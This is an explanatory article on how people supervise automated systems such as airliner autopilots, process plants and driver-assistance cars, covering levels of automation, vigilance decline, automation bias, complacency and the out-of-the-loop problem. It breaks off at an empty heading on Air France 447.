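# Human supervision of automated systems: monitoring the machine and being able to change its goals

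## What does it mean to supervise an automated system?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it carry them out and intervenes when needed. Pilots do this for most of a flight, as do staff in power station control rooms and drivers whose cars are steering themselves along a motorway. More recently, people have begun to supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human input between them. The person supervising any of these machines is called the operator.

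An airliner is flying at 35,000 feet with its autopilot on when an air traffic controller clears the crew to descend to 10,000 feet. One pilot sets an altitude selector to 10,000 and pushes a button to start the descent. The autopilot lowers the nose, the engines fall back to idle, and neither pilot needs to touch the flight controls for the next quarter of an hour.

The crew still has several jobs, which are easy to confuse. They set the goal when they turned the dial. Watching means checking height, speed and path on the way down. Understanding means working out why the aircraft is behaving as it is. If it is losing height more slowly than the pilots expected, the target speed may be low, the ice protection may be keeping the engines above their normal idle, or the button may have selected a different kind of descent from the one they intended. Intervening might mean extending the speed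 brakes, panels on the wings that add drag. Resuming control means switching the autopilot off and flying by hand. Pilots who watch carefully may still not understand what the aircraft is doing, which leaves them poorly prepared to resume control.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the crew's work in a draft circular, *AC 120-FPM* (2022), as planning the aircraft's path and energy, executing the plan, and making sure the aircraft follows it. The autopilot takes over much of the execution, but the crew remains responsible for planning and for making sure the aircraft follows the plan.

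To do all this, the pilots need situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In the descent, this might mean seeing the altimeter pass 12,000 feet, recognising that the aircraft is still too fast, and foreseeing that it will reach the next point on the route before it has slowed enough.

### What the automation on an airliner does

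The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces. It typically controls pitch (nose up or down), roll (one wing up, the other down) and yaw (nose left or right), according to the FAA's certification guide for manufacturers, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014). The autothrottle, or autothrust, sets engine power. Both work by feedback, repeatedly measuring a quantity such as speed, comparing it with a target and correcting the difference.

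The flight management system stores the route as a series of waypoints, which are named positions on the map, and sends commands to the autopilot and autothrottle so that the aircraft follows the route at the planned heights and speeds. The crew can command the same descent in two ways. They can program it in advance by entering a height and speed for a waypoint, and the system then calculates where the descent should start. Or they can dial a height into the panel when the controller calls. *Automatic Flight*, a reference article on these systems, calls programming "strategic" operation and dialling "tactical".

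All of this equipment has modes, which are states that determine the machine's goal and how it responds to a given input. One common descent mode holds a set rate of descent, say 1,500 feet a minute, while the autothrottle controls the speed. Another leaves the engines at idle and holds the airspeed by raising or lowering the nose, so the rate of descent varies. Both take the aircraft to 10,000 feet, but along different paths.

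Modes also change without anyone pressing a button. During a descent, the mode that will level the aircraft off is usually "armed", meaning that the crew has set it up but the conditions for it have not yet been met. Near 10,000 feet, the autopilot switches to altitude capture, a brief mode for levelling off. The FAA points out that during this mode the pilots' actions may affect the aircraft differently than they did a minute earlier. In a mode reversion, the system drops back to an earlier or default mode that the crew did not request.

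The US certification rule for airliners, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal code), requires a display of the current mode and any armed modes, transitions and reversions. The position of the selector switch does not count as such a display, because it shows what the pilot last selected and the mode may have changed since.

### The supervisor's loop

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contributed most to the theory of this kind of work. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine specialists, traced the term "supervisory control" to the supervision of human staff. A supervisor gives general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. The more capable the staff, the less the supervisor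 needs to get involved.

Under Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it. The computer closes its own control loop through sensors, actuators and the outside world, so it can act on new information with only blanket authorisation from the person. The looser definition also includes computers that turn an operator's command into detailed actions without checking the outcome as they go. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that the supervisor may not know which of the two kinds of machine is at work, because he or she sees and acts only through the computer.

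They described the supervisor's behaviour as a cycle of five steps, and the descending airliner goes through all of them:

1. **Plan.** The crew decides what the automation should do and when. They choose where to start down and how fast to fly.
2. **Instruct.** They put the plan into the computer, by programming the route or setting the panel.
3. **Monitor.** They watch the automation run and make small adjustments to its targets while it keeps control, for instance by taking ten knots off the selected speed.
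4. **Intervene.** They break into the automatic loop, to end one task and start another or to deal with an emergency by hand.
5. **Learn.** They take from the experience whatever will improve the next plan. A crew that arrived too high today will start down earlier tomorrow.

The steps run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a quick inner loop. An intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning feeds into planning over a much longer period. In his short position statement *Automation*, Sheridan lists six functions instead of five because he separates diagnosing problems from monitoring. The longer list fits the cockpit better, since a pilot can notice that something is wrong without knowing why.

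A supervisor acts occasionally rather than continuously, and the work depends more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination. Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that a person in charge of a complex, partly autonomous system cannot be aware of all the events in it at once.

One reason for keeping a person in an automated system, they reported in 1984, was the common belief that people were far better than any computer at finding a good course of action in unusual situations, partly because nobody could write down the criteria for success in advance. They gave the example of a nuclear power station, where electronics trigger the emergency systems in an extreme fault, but the staff must take the follow-up actions and handle lesser faults entirely themselves. Bainbridge (1983) similarly pointed out that even highly automated systems need people to supervise, adjust and maintain them.

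### Levels and stages of automation

"Automated" covers a wide range, from a computer that offers suggestions to one that acts and keeps quiet about it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out a ten-point scale that researchers have used ever since. In the version that later papers usually print, it runs as follows:

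1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
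9. It acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it.
10. It decides and acts on everything and takes no account of the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a good deal to a supervisor because at level 6 the action goes ahead even if the supervisor is looking elsewhere, while at level 5 nothing happens. An autopilot that levels off at 10,000 feet by itself and changes the mode display as it does so is at about level 7.

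*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, because a single level cannot describe a machine that does some parts of a job and leaves others to the operator. For example, an airliner's collision warning system detects another aircraft, works out that the two paths are too close and selects an escape manoeuvre, which on most aircraft the pilot has to fly. The first three stages are almost wholly automatic and the fourth is usually manual. When the crew dials a descent into an ordinary autopilot, the roles are nearly reversed, because the crew makes the decision and the autopilot acts on it.

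Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to use the model when choosing what to automate and how far. They warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so automating one stage also changes the work at the others. Researchers still disagree about whether such scales are useful for design, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports the dispute without settling it. The scales remain the common reference for describing how work is divided between people and machines.

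### What Level 2 and Level 3 ask of a driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines a separate scale for cars in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, full driving automation. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for supervision.

At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take control at any moment. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of traffic jam assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance on a congested freeway. Under the standard, this person is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals", according to the official chart reprinted by the education group PAVE in *Autonomous Vehicles*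 (2026).

At Level 3 (conditional driving automation), the system drives without supervision but can signal the driver to take over. The driver may stop watching the road but must remain able to respond to this signal, called a takeover request. An earlier edition of SAE International's standard *J3016* (2016) required a Level 3 system to be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after making the request. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, says Level 3 is not widely available in vehicles consumers can buy.

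So a Level 2 driver has to notice a problem, possibly with no signal from the car, while a Level 3 driver has to take over when the car signals. The airline crew in the descent is closer to Level 2. The US certification rule for autopilots assumes that the pilot will begin to correct a malfunction "within a reasonable period of time", so an attentive pilot is part of the safety case.

An SAE level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one journey can include several levels. The level describes the role the driver is meant to perform, which may differ from what the driver does. In SAE International's example, a driver who uses adaptive cruise control (a Level 1 feature that manages speed but not steering) without watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The same reasoning applies at Level 2, so the level alone is not evidence that anyone is supervising.

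### Stopping, overriding and changing the goal

Whether an operator can actually supervise a machine depends partly on three properties of the machine. Observability is how well the operator can see what the machine is doing and why. Predictability is how well the operator can tell what it will do next. Both contribute to the operator's situation awareness. Directability is how well the operator can change the machine's actions, plans and goals while it is working, and these kinds of change differ from one another more than they first appear to.

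Suppose that the airliner is passing 20,000 feet on its way to 10,000, and a pilot wants something different to happen.

The pilot can turn off the autopilot. The eCFR rule requires a quick-disengage control for the autopilot on both control wheels, and a visual and audible warning once the autopilot is off. The autopilot then no longer flies the aircraft to its 10,000-foot target, and a pilot has to take over immediately.

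The pilot can override a single action. The FAA defines an override as an action meant to prevent, oppose or alter what the system is doing "without first disengaging that function". For example, a pilot might pull hard on the controls to avoid another aircraft. With many autopilots, a firm enough pull also disconnects the system (the FAA mentions 25 pounds of force on some types), which turns the override into a stop. Some autothrottles instead stay engaged while the pilot moves the thrust levers by hand, then resume their old target when the pilot lets go. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case of supervisory control is also an override. A lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors, without changing the lift's destination.

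The pilot can also change the goal. The controller calls again and asks for the aircraft to stop its descent at 14,000 feet because other traffic is crossing below. The pilot dials in 14,000, and the autopilot continues descending and levels off there. Had the pilot disengaged the autopilot instead, he or she would have had to level off by hand. An override would have left the target at 10,000 feet, and the autopilot would have resumed its descent to that altitude as soon as the pilot released the controls.

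Goals also nest inside one another. Sheridan and Hennessy, drawing on work by Jens Rasmussen and Morten Lind, put the reason for a decision one level up and the means of carrying it out one level down. The crew wants 14,000 feet because the arrival route calls for it, and wants that route because it leads to the airport. Selecting a new altitude on the panel doesn't change the programmed route. If the airport closes, the crew has to change a higher-level goal in the flight management system, and the altitudes and speeds below it have to change too. Goals can also conflict, as when a pilot commands a climb and then selects an altitude below the aircraft. Under FAA guidance, the crew should be able to see what the system will do by default.

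## Why do people miss the failures of a reliable machine?

An operator who can stop, override or redirect a machine still has to notice when to do so. That is hardest when the machine almost never fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the best-known explanation in 1983. Experiments before and since support much of it, but they suggest that inattention is only part of the problem.

### Bainbridge's argument

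Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, where an operator may spend hours watching normal readings. Citing vigilance research from the 1940s, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms to detect abnormal readings. But somebody has to notice when an alarm fails, and operators do not watch equipment closely after it has worked well for a long time. Making operators keep a log is a classic way to force attention, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

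The operator also has to know what correct behaviour looks like. In a batch process, temperature and pressure follow a planned course, so a reading that is right at ten o'clock may be wrong at eleven. A screen could show the current target beside each reading, but a computer that can work out the targets can also make the comparison. The operator then has little reason to keep watching a screen that almost never shows a fault.

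Speed also makes failures hard to catch, and Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". When engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer makes it faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, and even that is awkward if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. If the operator and the computer disagree, it is unclear which to believe.

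Automatic control can hide a fault. If a tank starts to leak, the controller may hold the level steady by opening the inlet valve further, until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor such unusual movements and to fail obviously. She thought that when people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make those decisions using methods and at a pace that people can follow, even if that is technically less efficient.

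In a 2017 tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch judged these problems still unresolved, but "impossible" is too strong for some of them. A pilot who cannot repeat the flight computer's calculations can still see that the aircraft is turning away from its destination. Operators can judge whether a result is acceptable only if they have some idea, independent of the computer, of what it should be. Bainbridge's claim about attention depends on experiments.

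### Watching for rare signals

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). The operators were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more and more of the faint blips as a patrol went on.

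Mackworth built a simple imitation of the job. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes a 6-inch pointer that moved round a blank white face in equal steps, one every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the observer had to report. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* puts the rate at about 12 skips per half-hour, or roughly one movement in 150. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

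The US National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Many later experiments found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The drop is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

Bainbridge's half-hour is a fair summary of when performance falls, but people do not stop seeing signals altogether. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. In one, the share of signals that observers detected fell from about 85 percent to about 75 percent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 percent to slightly above 50. An observer who misses this many signals is useful as a second check but unreliable as the only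 safeguard.

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about what causes this decline. In signal detection theory, it could be a fall in the observer's sensitivity or a rise in their criterion. Each event leaves an impression on the observer, and the impressions left by signals and ordinary events overlap in strength. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average strengths of the two kinds of impression, measured in standard deviations. When it falls, the observer becomes worse at telling signals from ordinary events. The criterion is how strong an impression must be before the observer reports a signal. An observer whose criterion rises can still tell signals from ordinary events as well as before, but reports fewer doubtful cases and so misses more signals and raises fewer false alarms.

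A higher criterion can be sensible when signals are rare. Someone who wants to make as few errors as possible should report a signal only when the evidence for it outweighs the odds against it. The evidence must favour a signal by more than 9 to 1 if one event in ten is a signal, and by more than 99 to 1 if one in a hundred is. People who learn during a session that signals are rare should therefore become more reluctant to report them, unless a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

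This seems to explain much of the decline. *The vigilance decrement* describes A. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies, which found that people tended to report too many signals at first and then cut back until they reported roughly as many as there were. Rarity also matters when people don't have to keep watch for long. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people doing a simulated baggage search missed 7 percent of targets when half the bags contained one and 30 percent when about one in a hundred did.

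Researchers still dispute whether sensitivity also falls. One recent experiment found a higher criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses, which are moments when the person is not attending at all. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies using the same method found only the criterion shift and the lapses. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that some apparent losses of sensitivity are statistical artefacts but argues against dismissing them all, since demanding tasks may produce real losses. The remedy for a supervisor depends on the cause. Rest may reduce lapses, but a well-rested operator may still not know how serious a missed failure would be.

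### Watching a machine that does the watching

Mackworth's observers looked for signals themselves, but an operator who supervises automation usually has a machine to do that and must catch whatever it misses. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this arrangement with 40 people on a desktop flight simulator. They kept a marker on target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions and dealt with them. When the routine missed a malfunction, the participant had to step in.

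The routine caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5 percent) at its high setting and 9 of 16 (about 56 percent) at its low setting. For some participants it stayed at one setting throughout four 30-minute sessions, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. People with the constant routine detected about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the variable routine detected about four-fifths. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes with the automation.

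When the experimenters removed the other tasks and left only the gauges, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Boredom alone doesn't easily explain this, because people with nothing else to do should be more bored. Competition for attention fits better. In the other tasks, the marker drifted and the tanks emptied if nobody acted, while the gauges seemed to need no attention.

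High reliability cannot be the whole explanation either, since the constant condition included a routine that missed almost half the malfunctions. People who adjusted their checking to the failure rate would have watched that routine very closely. Performance that stays steady, even if it is poor, may let people get used to looking elsewhere.

Even the better routine missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, far more than an airline would tolerate. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) gave each participant only one failure in a 30-minute session, which is closer to real operations. More people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, whether they had one simple task or several complex ones. People with a single complex task caught it equally often in both periods. Poor monitoring therefore does not depend on repeated failures,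 and moderately demanding work may protect against it.

### Accepting the machine's silence, or its advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice or silence instead of looking for other evidence. It causes omission errors, in which people miss an event because the machine did not alert them to it, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simple simulated flight. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, and the other half had only the gauges. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was highly reliable but could make mistakes.

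On some events, the aid gave no prompt even though the gauges showed the problem. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 percent of these events, compared with 97 percent for students who never had an aid. On other events, the aid wrongly recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed the advice about 65 percent of the time.

The omissions resemble the failures in the 1993 experiment, in which people stopped looking. A commission error could also come from not looking, or it could come from looking at the gauge and trusting the aid instead. A clearer gauge might help people who don't look, but it would do little for people who trust the aid over the gauge. Students in a laboratory also risk nothing by being wrong, but Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) found both complacency and automation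 bias among experts as well as novices.

### When is it reasonable not to look?

In *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour* (2003), the engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency", arguing that a missed failure does not show that the operator was careless. An operator with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss some events. Before calling an operator complacent, a critic must work out how often an ideal operator would have looked.

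Suppose that checking the machine loses 1 unit of value, because it takes attention from other work, that a missed failure loses 1,000, and that a check always reveals a failure in time to prevent that loss. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of finding a failure is greater than 1 in 1,000. If the chance is 1 in 100, a check saves 10 units on average, ten times what it loses. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it saves 0.1 units, a tenth of what it loses, so a sensible operator does something else.

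High stakes can make checking worthwhile again, even when failures are rare. If a missed failure does 100,000 units of harm and the odds of a failure are 1 in 10,000, a look is worth 10 units. A machine's reliability alone is therefore not a good enough reason for an operator to stop checking it.

The chance of finding a failure also grows with the time since the last look, so a supervisor has to decide how long to wait between looks. Let *c* be the loss from taking one look, λ the average number of failures per minute, and *k* the loss for each minute a failure goes unnoticed. Someone who looks every *T* minutes will find a failure *T*/2 minutes after it occurs, on average. The total loss per minute is then about *c*/*T* + λ*kT*/2, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*k*).

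With *c* = 1, *k* = 20 and one failure per 1,000 minutes, the best interval between checks is 10 minutes. If engineers make the machine a hundred times more reliable, the best interval rises to 100 minutes. The operator is still checking at the best interval, but an average failure now goes unnoticed for 50 minutes instead of 5. Neither schedule helps much if a failure does its damage within two minutes.

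Moray's objection therefore means that many operators are not to blame for the failures they miss, but it does not show that relying on them is safe. A company may have good reason to ask for a person as a backstop, but it cannot assume that the person will check the machine more often than the job gives them reason to.

Low checking is an error only if the operator looked less often than the failure rate, the stakes and the demands of other work warranted. To establish this, researchers must record how often the operator looked as well as which failures were missed. Checking must also have been able to reveal the problem, which is doubtful when the controller is compensating for a leak. Blaming the operator seems fair only if he or she had a reasonable idea of the failure rate and the stakes.

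*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. Unlike in the arithmetic above, the best pattern of looking in this model didn't depend on the automation's reliability, so the right standard depends on the details of the task. By the model's standard, people in earlier data who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made them less so.

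The standard is easier to set when a machine gives a diagnosis, because researchers can list the readings a person would need to verify it. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey did this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), which tested 24 participants in a simulated process plant. The participants checked fewer readings than verification required, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. Incomplete checking of this kind is better evidence of complacency than a count of missed failures.

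A machine's failure rate is hard to know, especially if it changes. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* reanalyses a 2026 experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with a machine whose reliability could drop without warning. If such a machine's accuracy fell from 90 to 85 percent, it would make about 15 errors in 100 screens instead of 10, but an unchanged machine would also make 15 or more errors in about 7 percent of batches of 100. Even an operator who checked all 100 screens could not be sure that the accuracy had changed, and one who checked every tenth screen would need 1,000 screens to gather the same evidence. Checking rarely can be reasonable at the old failure rate, but it can also delay the discovery that the rate has changed.

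### Breaks, training and a second person

Breaks help people with simple watching tasks. In Shalev's account of the clock experiments, a half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. One group was also waiting for a telephone message. When it came after an hour and urged them to try harder, their performance rose sharply. The interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement, because Mackworth found elsewhere that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in performance.

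Returning the task to the operator for a while can also help. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, participants on a flight simulator watched the engines themselves for ten minutes midway through the second of three half-hour sessions. After the automation resumed, they caught more of its failures than before. Bainbridge had warned against making a machine fail more often just to keep people alert, since they would stop trusting it. A short spell of manual work avoids that problem and gives the operator practice in a skill that may otherwise fade.

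Training has a mixed record. In the process plant experiment, participants who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked more readings than those who had only been warned about them, but still fewer than they needed to. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Bonnie Rosenblatt, in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. That makes sense, because a recommendation gives a trained person something to doubt, whereas they will notice an event the machine fails to announce only if they are already looking.

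In the same experiment, teams of two missed as many unannounced events and followed as much wrong advice as people working alone. A second person helps most when the two people's errors are independent. If each misses 40 percent of failures for unrelated reasons, together they should miss only 16 percent. But two people who rely on the same aid are likely to miss the same failures, and each may assume that the other is checking.

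## What does an operator lose by leaving the control loop?

An operator who notices a failure still has to work out what has gone wrong and take over a task that the machine has been doing, perhaps for hours. After a failure, people who have only been watching a task are slower and perform it less well than people who were doing it all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, where the "loop" is the cycle of acting on a process, seeing the result and acting again.

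According to Bainbridge, an operator may lose current knowledge of the process, the ability to diagnose it, or the manual skill to control it. Current knowledge goes out of date within minutes, while the other two fade over months or years. A pilot with thousands of hours of hand-flying may still not know how fast the aircraft is going at that moment.

### Knowing what the process is doing

Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they were due to take control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Reading the dials was not enough, because operators mostly keep in mind predictions and decisions, for example that a tank will be full in twenty minutes or that an earlier valve change has yet to take effect.

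Operators build up this knowledge while controlling the process. If they have been watching a machine do it instead, they may have to start building it when the alarm sounds, and will make their first decisions on very little information.

How much this matters depends on how fast things go wrong. If the process can safely run for several minutes without intervention, the operator has time to think. Bainbridge argued that if a failure does its damage within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For failures in between, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them. Automatic shutdown works for a plant that is cheap and simple to shut down, but not for an aircraft in flight.

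### Why watching is not enough

People who watch a machine do a task can know less about what is happening than people who do it themselves, even when the same information is on the screen. The National Academies list three causes: lapses in monitoring, poor feedback from the machine, and lower engagement when the machine does more of the work. They draw partly on a 1995 experiment in which Endsley and Esin Kiris tried to separate these causes.

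Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of control over a series of navigation decisions. At the first level, participants decided without help. At the second, an expert system (a program that applies rules) recommended an option. At the third, the system acted if the participant agreed, and at the fourth, it acted unless the participant objected. At the fifth, it decided and acted alone. Then the system failed, and all the participants had to decide unaided.

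People who had worked under full automation took longest to make decisions after the failure and had the lowest situation awareness. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm. People who had worked with automation took in the basic facts about as well as those who had decided for themselves, but they had a poorer grasp of what the facts meant.

Inattention alone doesn't easily explain that result, because people who had stopped looking should have missed the facts too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. According to the review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a person in direct control plans, makes decisions and selects responses. Someone monitoring only needs to scan the information and compare it with learned expectations, and can do this without working out how the pieces fit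 together.

If activity matters, so should which part of the task is automated. Endsley and David Kaber tested this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people ran a simulated control task that involved monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Automating the carrying out of the option helped routine performance most but hurt recovery when the automation failed. When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, but performance improved only slightly.

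The second finding is hard to reconcile with the 1995 experiment, in which automated decisions were associated with poorer awareness. People who no longer have to make decisions may be able to pay more attention to the situation, as long as they aren't occupied with another task. Higher awareness did not guarantee a good recovery, however. The person who takes over also has to act, and may be out of practice.

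### Does more automation make failures worse?

These experiments suggest a trade-off that human-factors researchers call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. More automation should improve performance while the automation works but worsen performance when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, which tested this idea.

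The 2014 analysis ranked each study's conditions from least to most automated. A condition counted as more automated if the machine had more authority at a given stage of the task or took over later stages, such as choosing or carrying out an action. The analysis then used Kendall's tau to compare this ranking with the ranking of the results. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

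| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but the individual studies vary. Of the nine that measured performance after a breakdown, five found worse performance with more automation, and the rest found little or no such effect. Five studies found a loss of situation awareness, four found no difference and two found a gain. Tau also measures only how consistently one thing rises or falls with another, so an average of −0.34 could mean that operators took one second longer to recover or one minute longer.

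The trade-off looked much stronger in six studies that compared a machine that analyses information with one that also selects the action. In these, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. One explanation is that people better remember and understand what they have produced themselves, so choosing an action keeps them informed. But only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak support for a design rule.

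In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of the effect by having 204 students control simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30. Students with the more powerful version resolved about as many of the missed conflicts as the other students but took 12.1 seconds longer, so in this task the out-of-the-loop problem was one of delay, which can still matter a great deal if the aircraft are already close.

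The critics' main complaint is that most of the evidence comes from students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used anyone else. They saw little sign of the trade-off in those four. Unlike a licensed reactor operator, a student who learned the task that morning has no long experience to fall back on.

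In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested whether more automation makes operators worse at handling failures. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station, with a computer system that could take over different amounts of the work. It did not, and the crews' situation awareness went up with more automation.

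Wickens and his colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect. The failures were in the plant, where a valve stuck, while the computer system that guided the crews kept working, so nobody had to take over a job from it. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked which readings were important, but an experienced operator might know that without knowing what the readings were. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could easily have missed a real difference. The crews also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased.

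In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept to their conclusion. They had further evidence from an experiment described in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), in which automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the records for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop and had process experts examine 17 suspicious cases, but they did not find the decline they had expected. In another experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting how people handled failures. However, most of those participants were engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the automated procedures.

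The objection about the stuck valve is the most important one. In real accidents, the automation often works as designed while the underlying equipment fails, so a plant fault is a fair test of whether crews can cope with trouble, but a poor one of whether they can take over the automation's work. The control-room studies are therefore good reason not to assume that every increase in automation makes professionals worse in an emergency. They do not show that professionals can resume an automated task without a loss, and Wickens and his colleagues accept that this question is still open for complex workplaces.

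### Which skills fade

Bainbridge expected skilled operators who spend a long time monitoring to become more like novices, because the first skills they lose are fine judgements of how much to adjust a process and when. She described how a skilled operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-judged adjustments, after which it settles quickly, while a novice overshoots, corrects too far and sends the process back and forth around the target.

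An operator who has left the control loop has trouble telling whether an odd response from the process comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over because something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a time when they have less.

The knowledge operators need for diagnosis fades in a similar way. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. She worried that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never get the chance to learn. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that armed forces have a related problem, since soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never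 perform for real.

The evidence from pilots supports her on diagnosis more than on manual control. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Werfelman (2015) reported in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots were still good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

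Casner told Inside Science that pilots without automation have to build a picture of the flight and keep updating it, which is "flat-out intellectual work". Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks. This suggests that how much a pilot thinks while monitoring may matter, as well as how many hours they fly by hand.

The study tested each pilot at only one point in a career, so it could not measure how much anyone had lost. But research in the 1970s had found a similar pattern after breaks from flying. Procedures and mental calculation faded within months, while well-learned control skills lasted. The pilots' good hand control may also be weak evidence about process operators, because most airline pilots still take off and usually land by hand, whereas someone in an automated plant may not touch the controls for a year.

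### Air France 447

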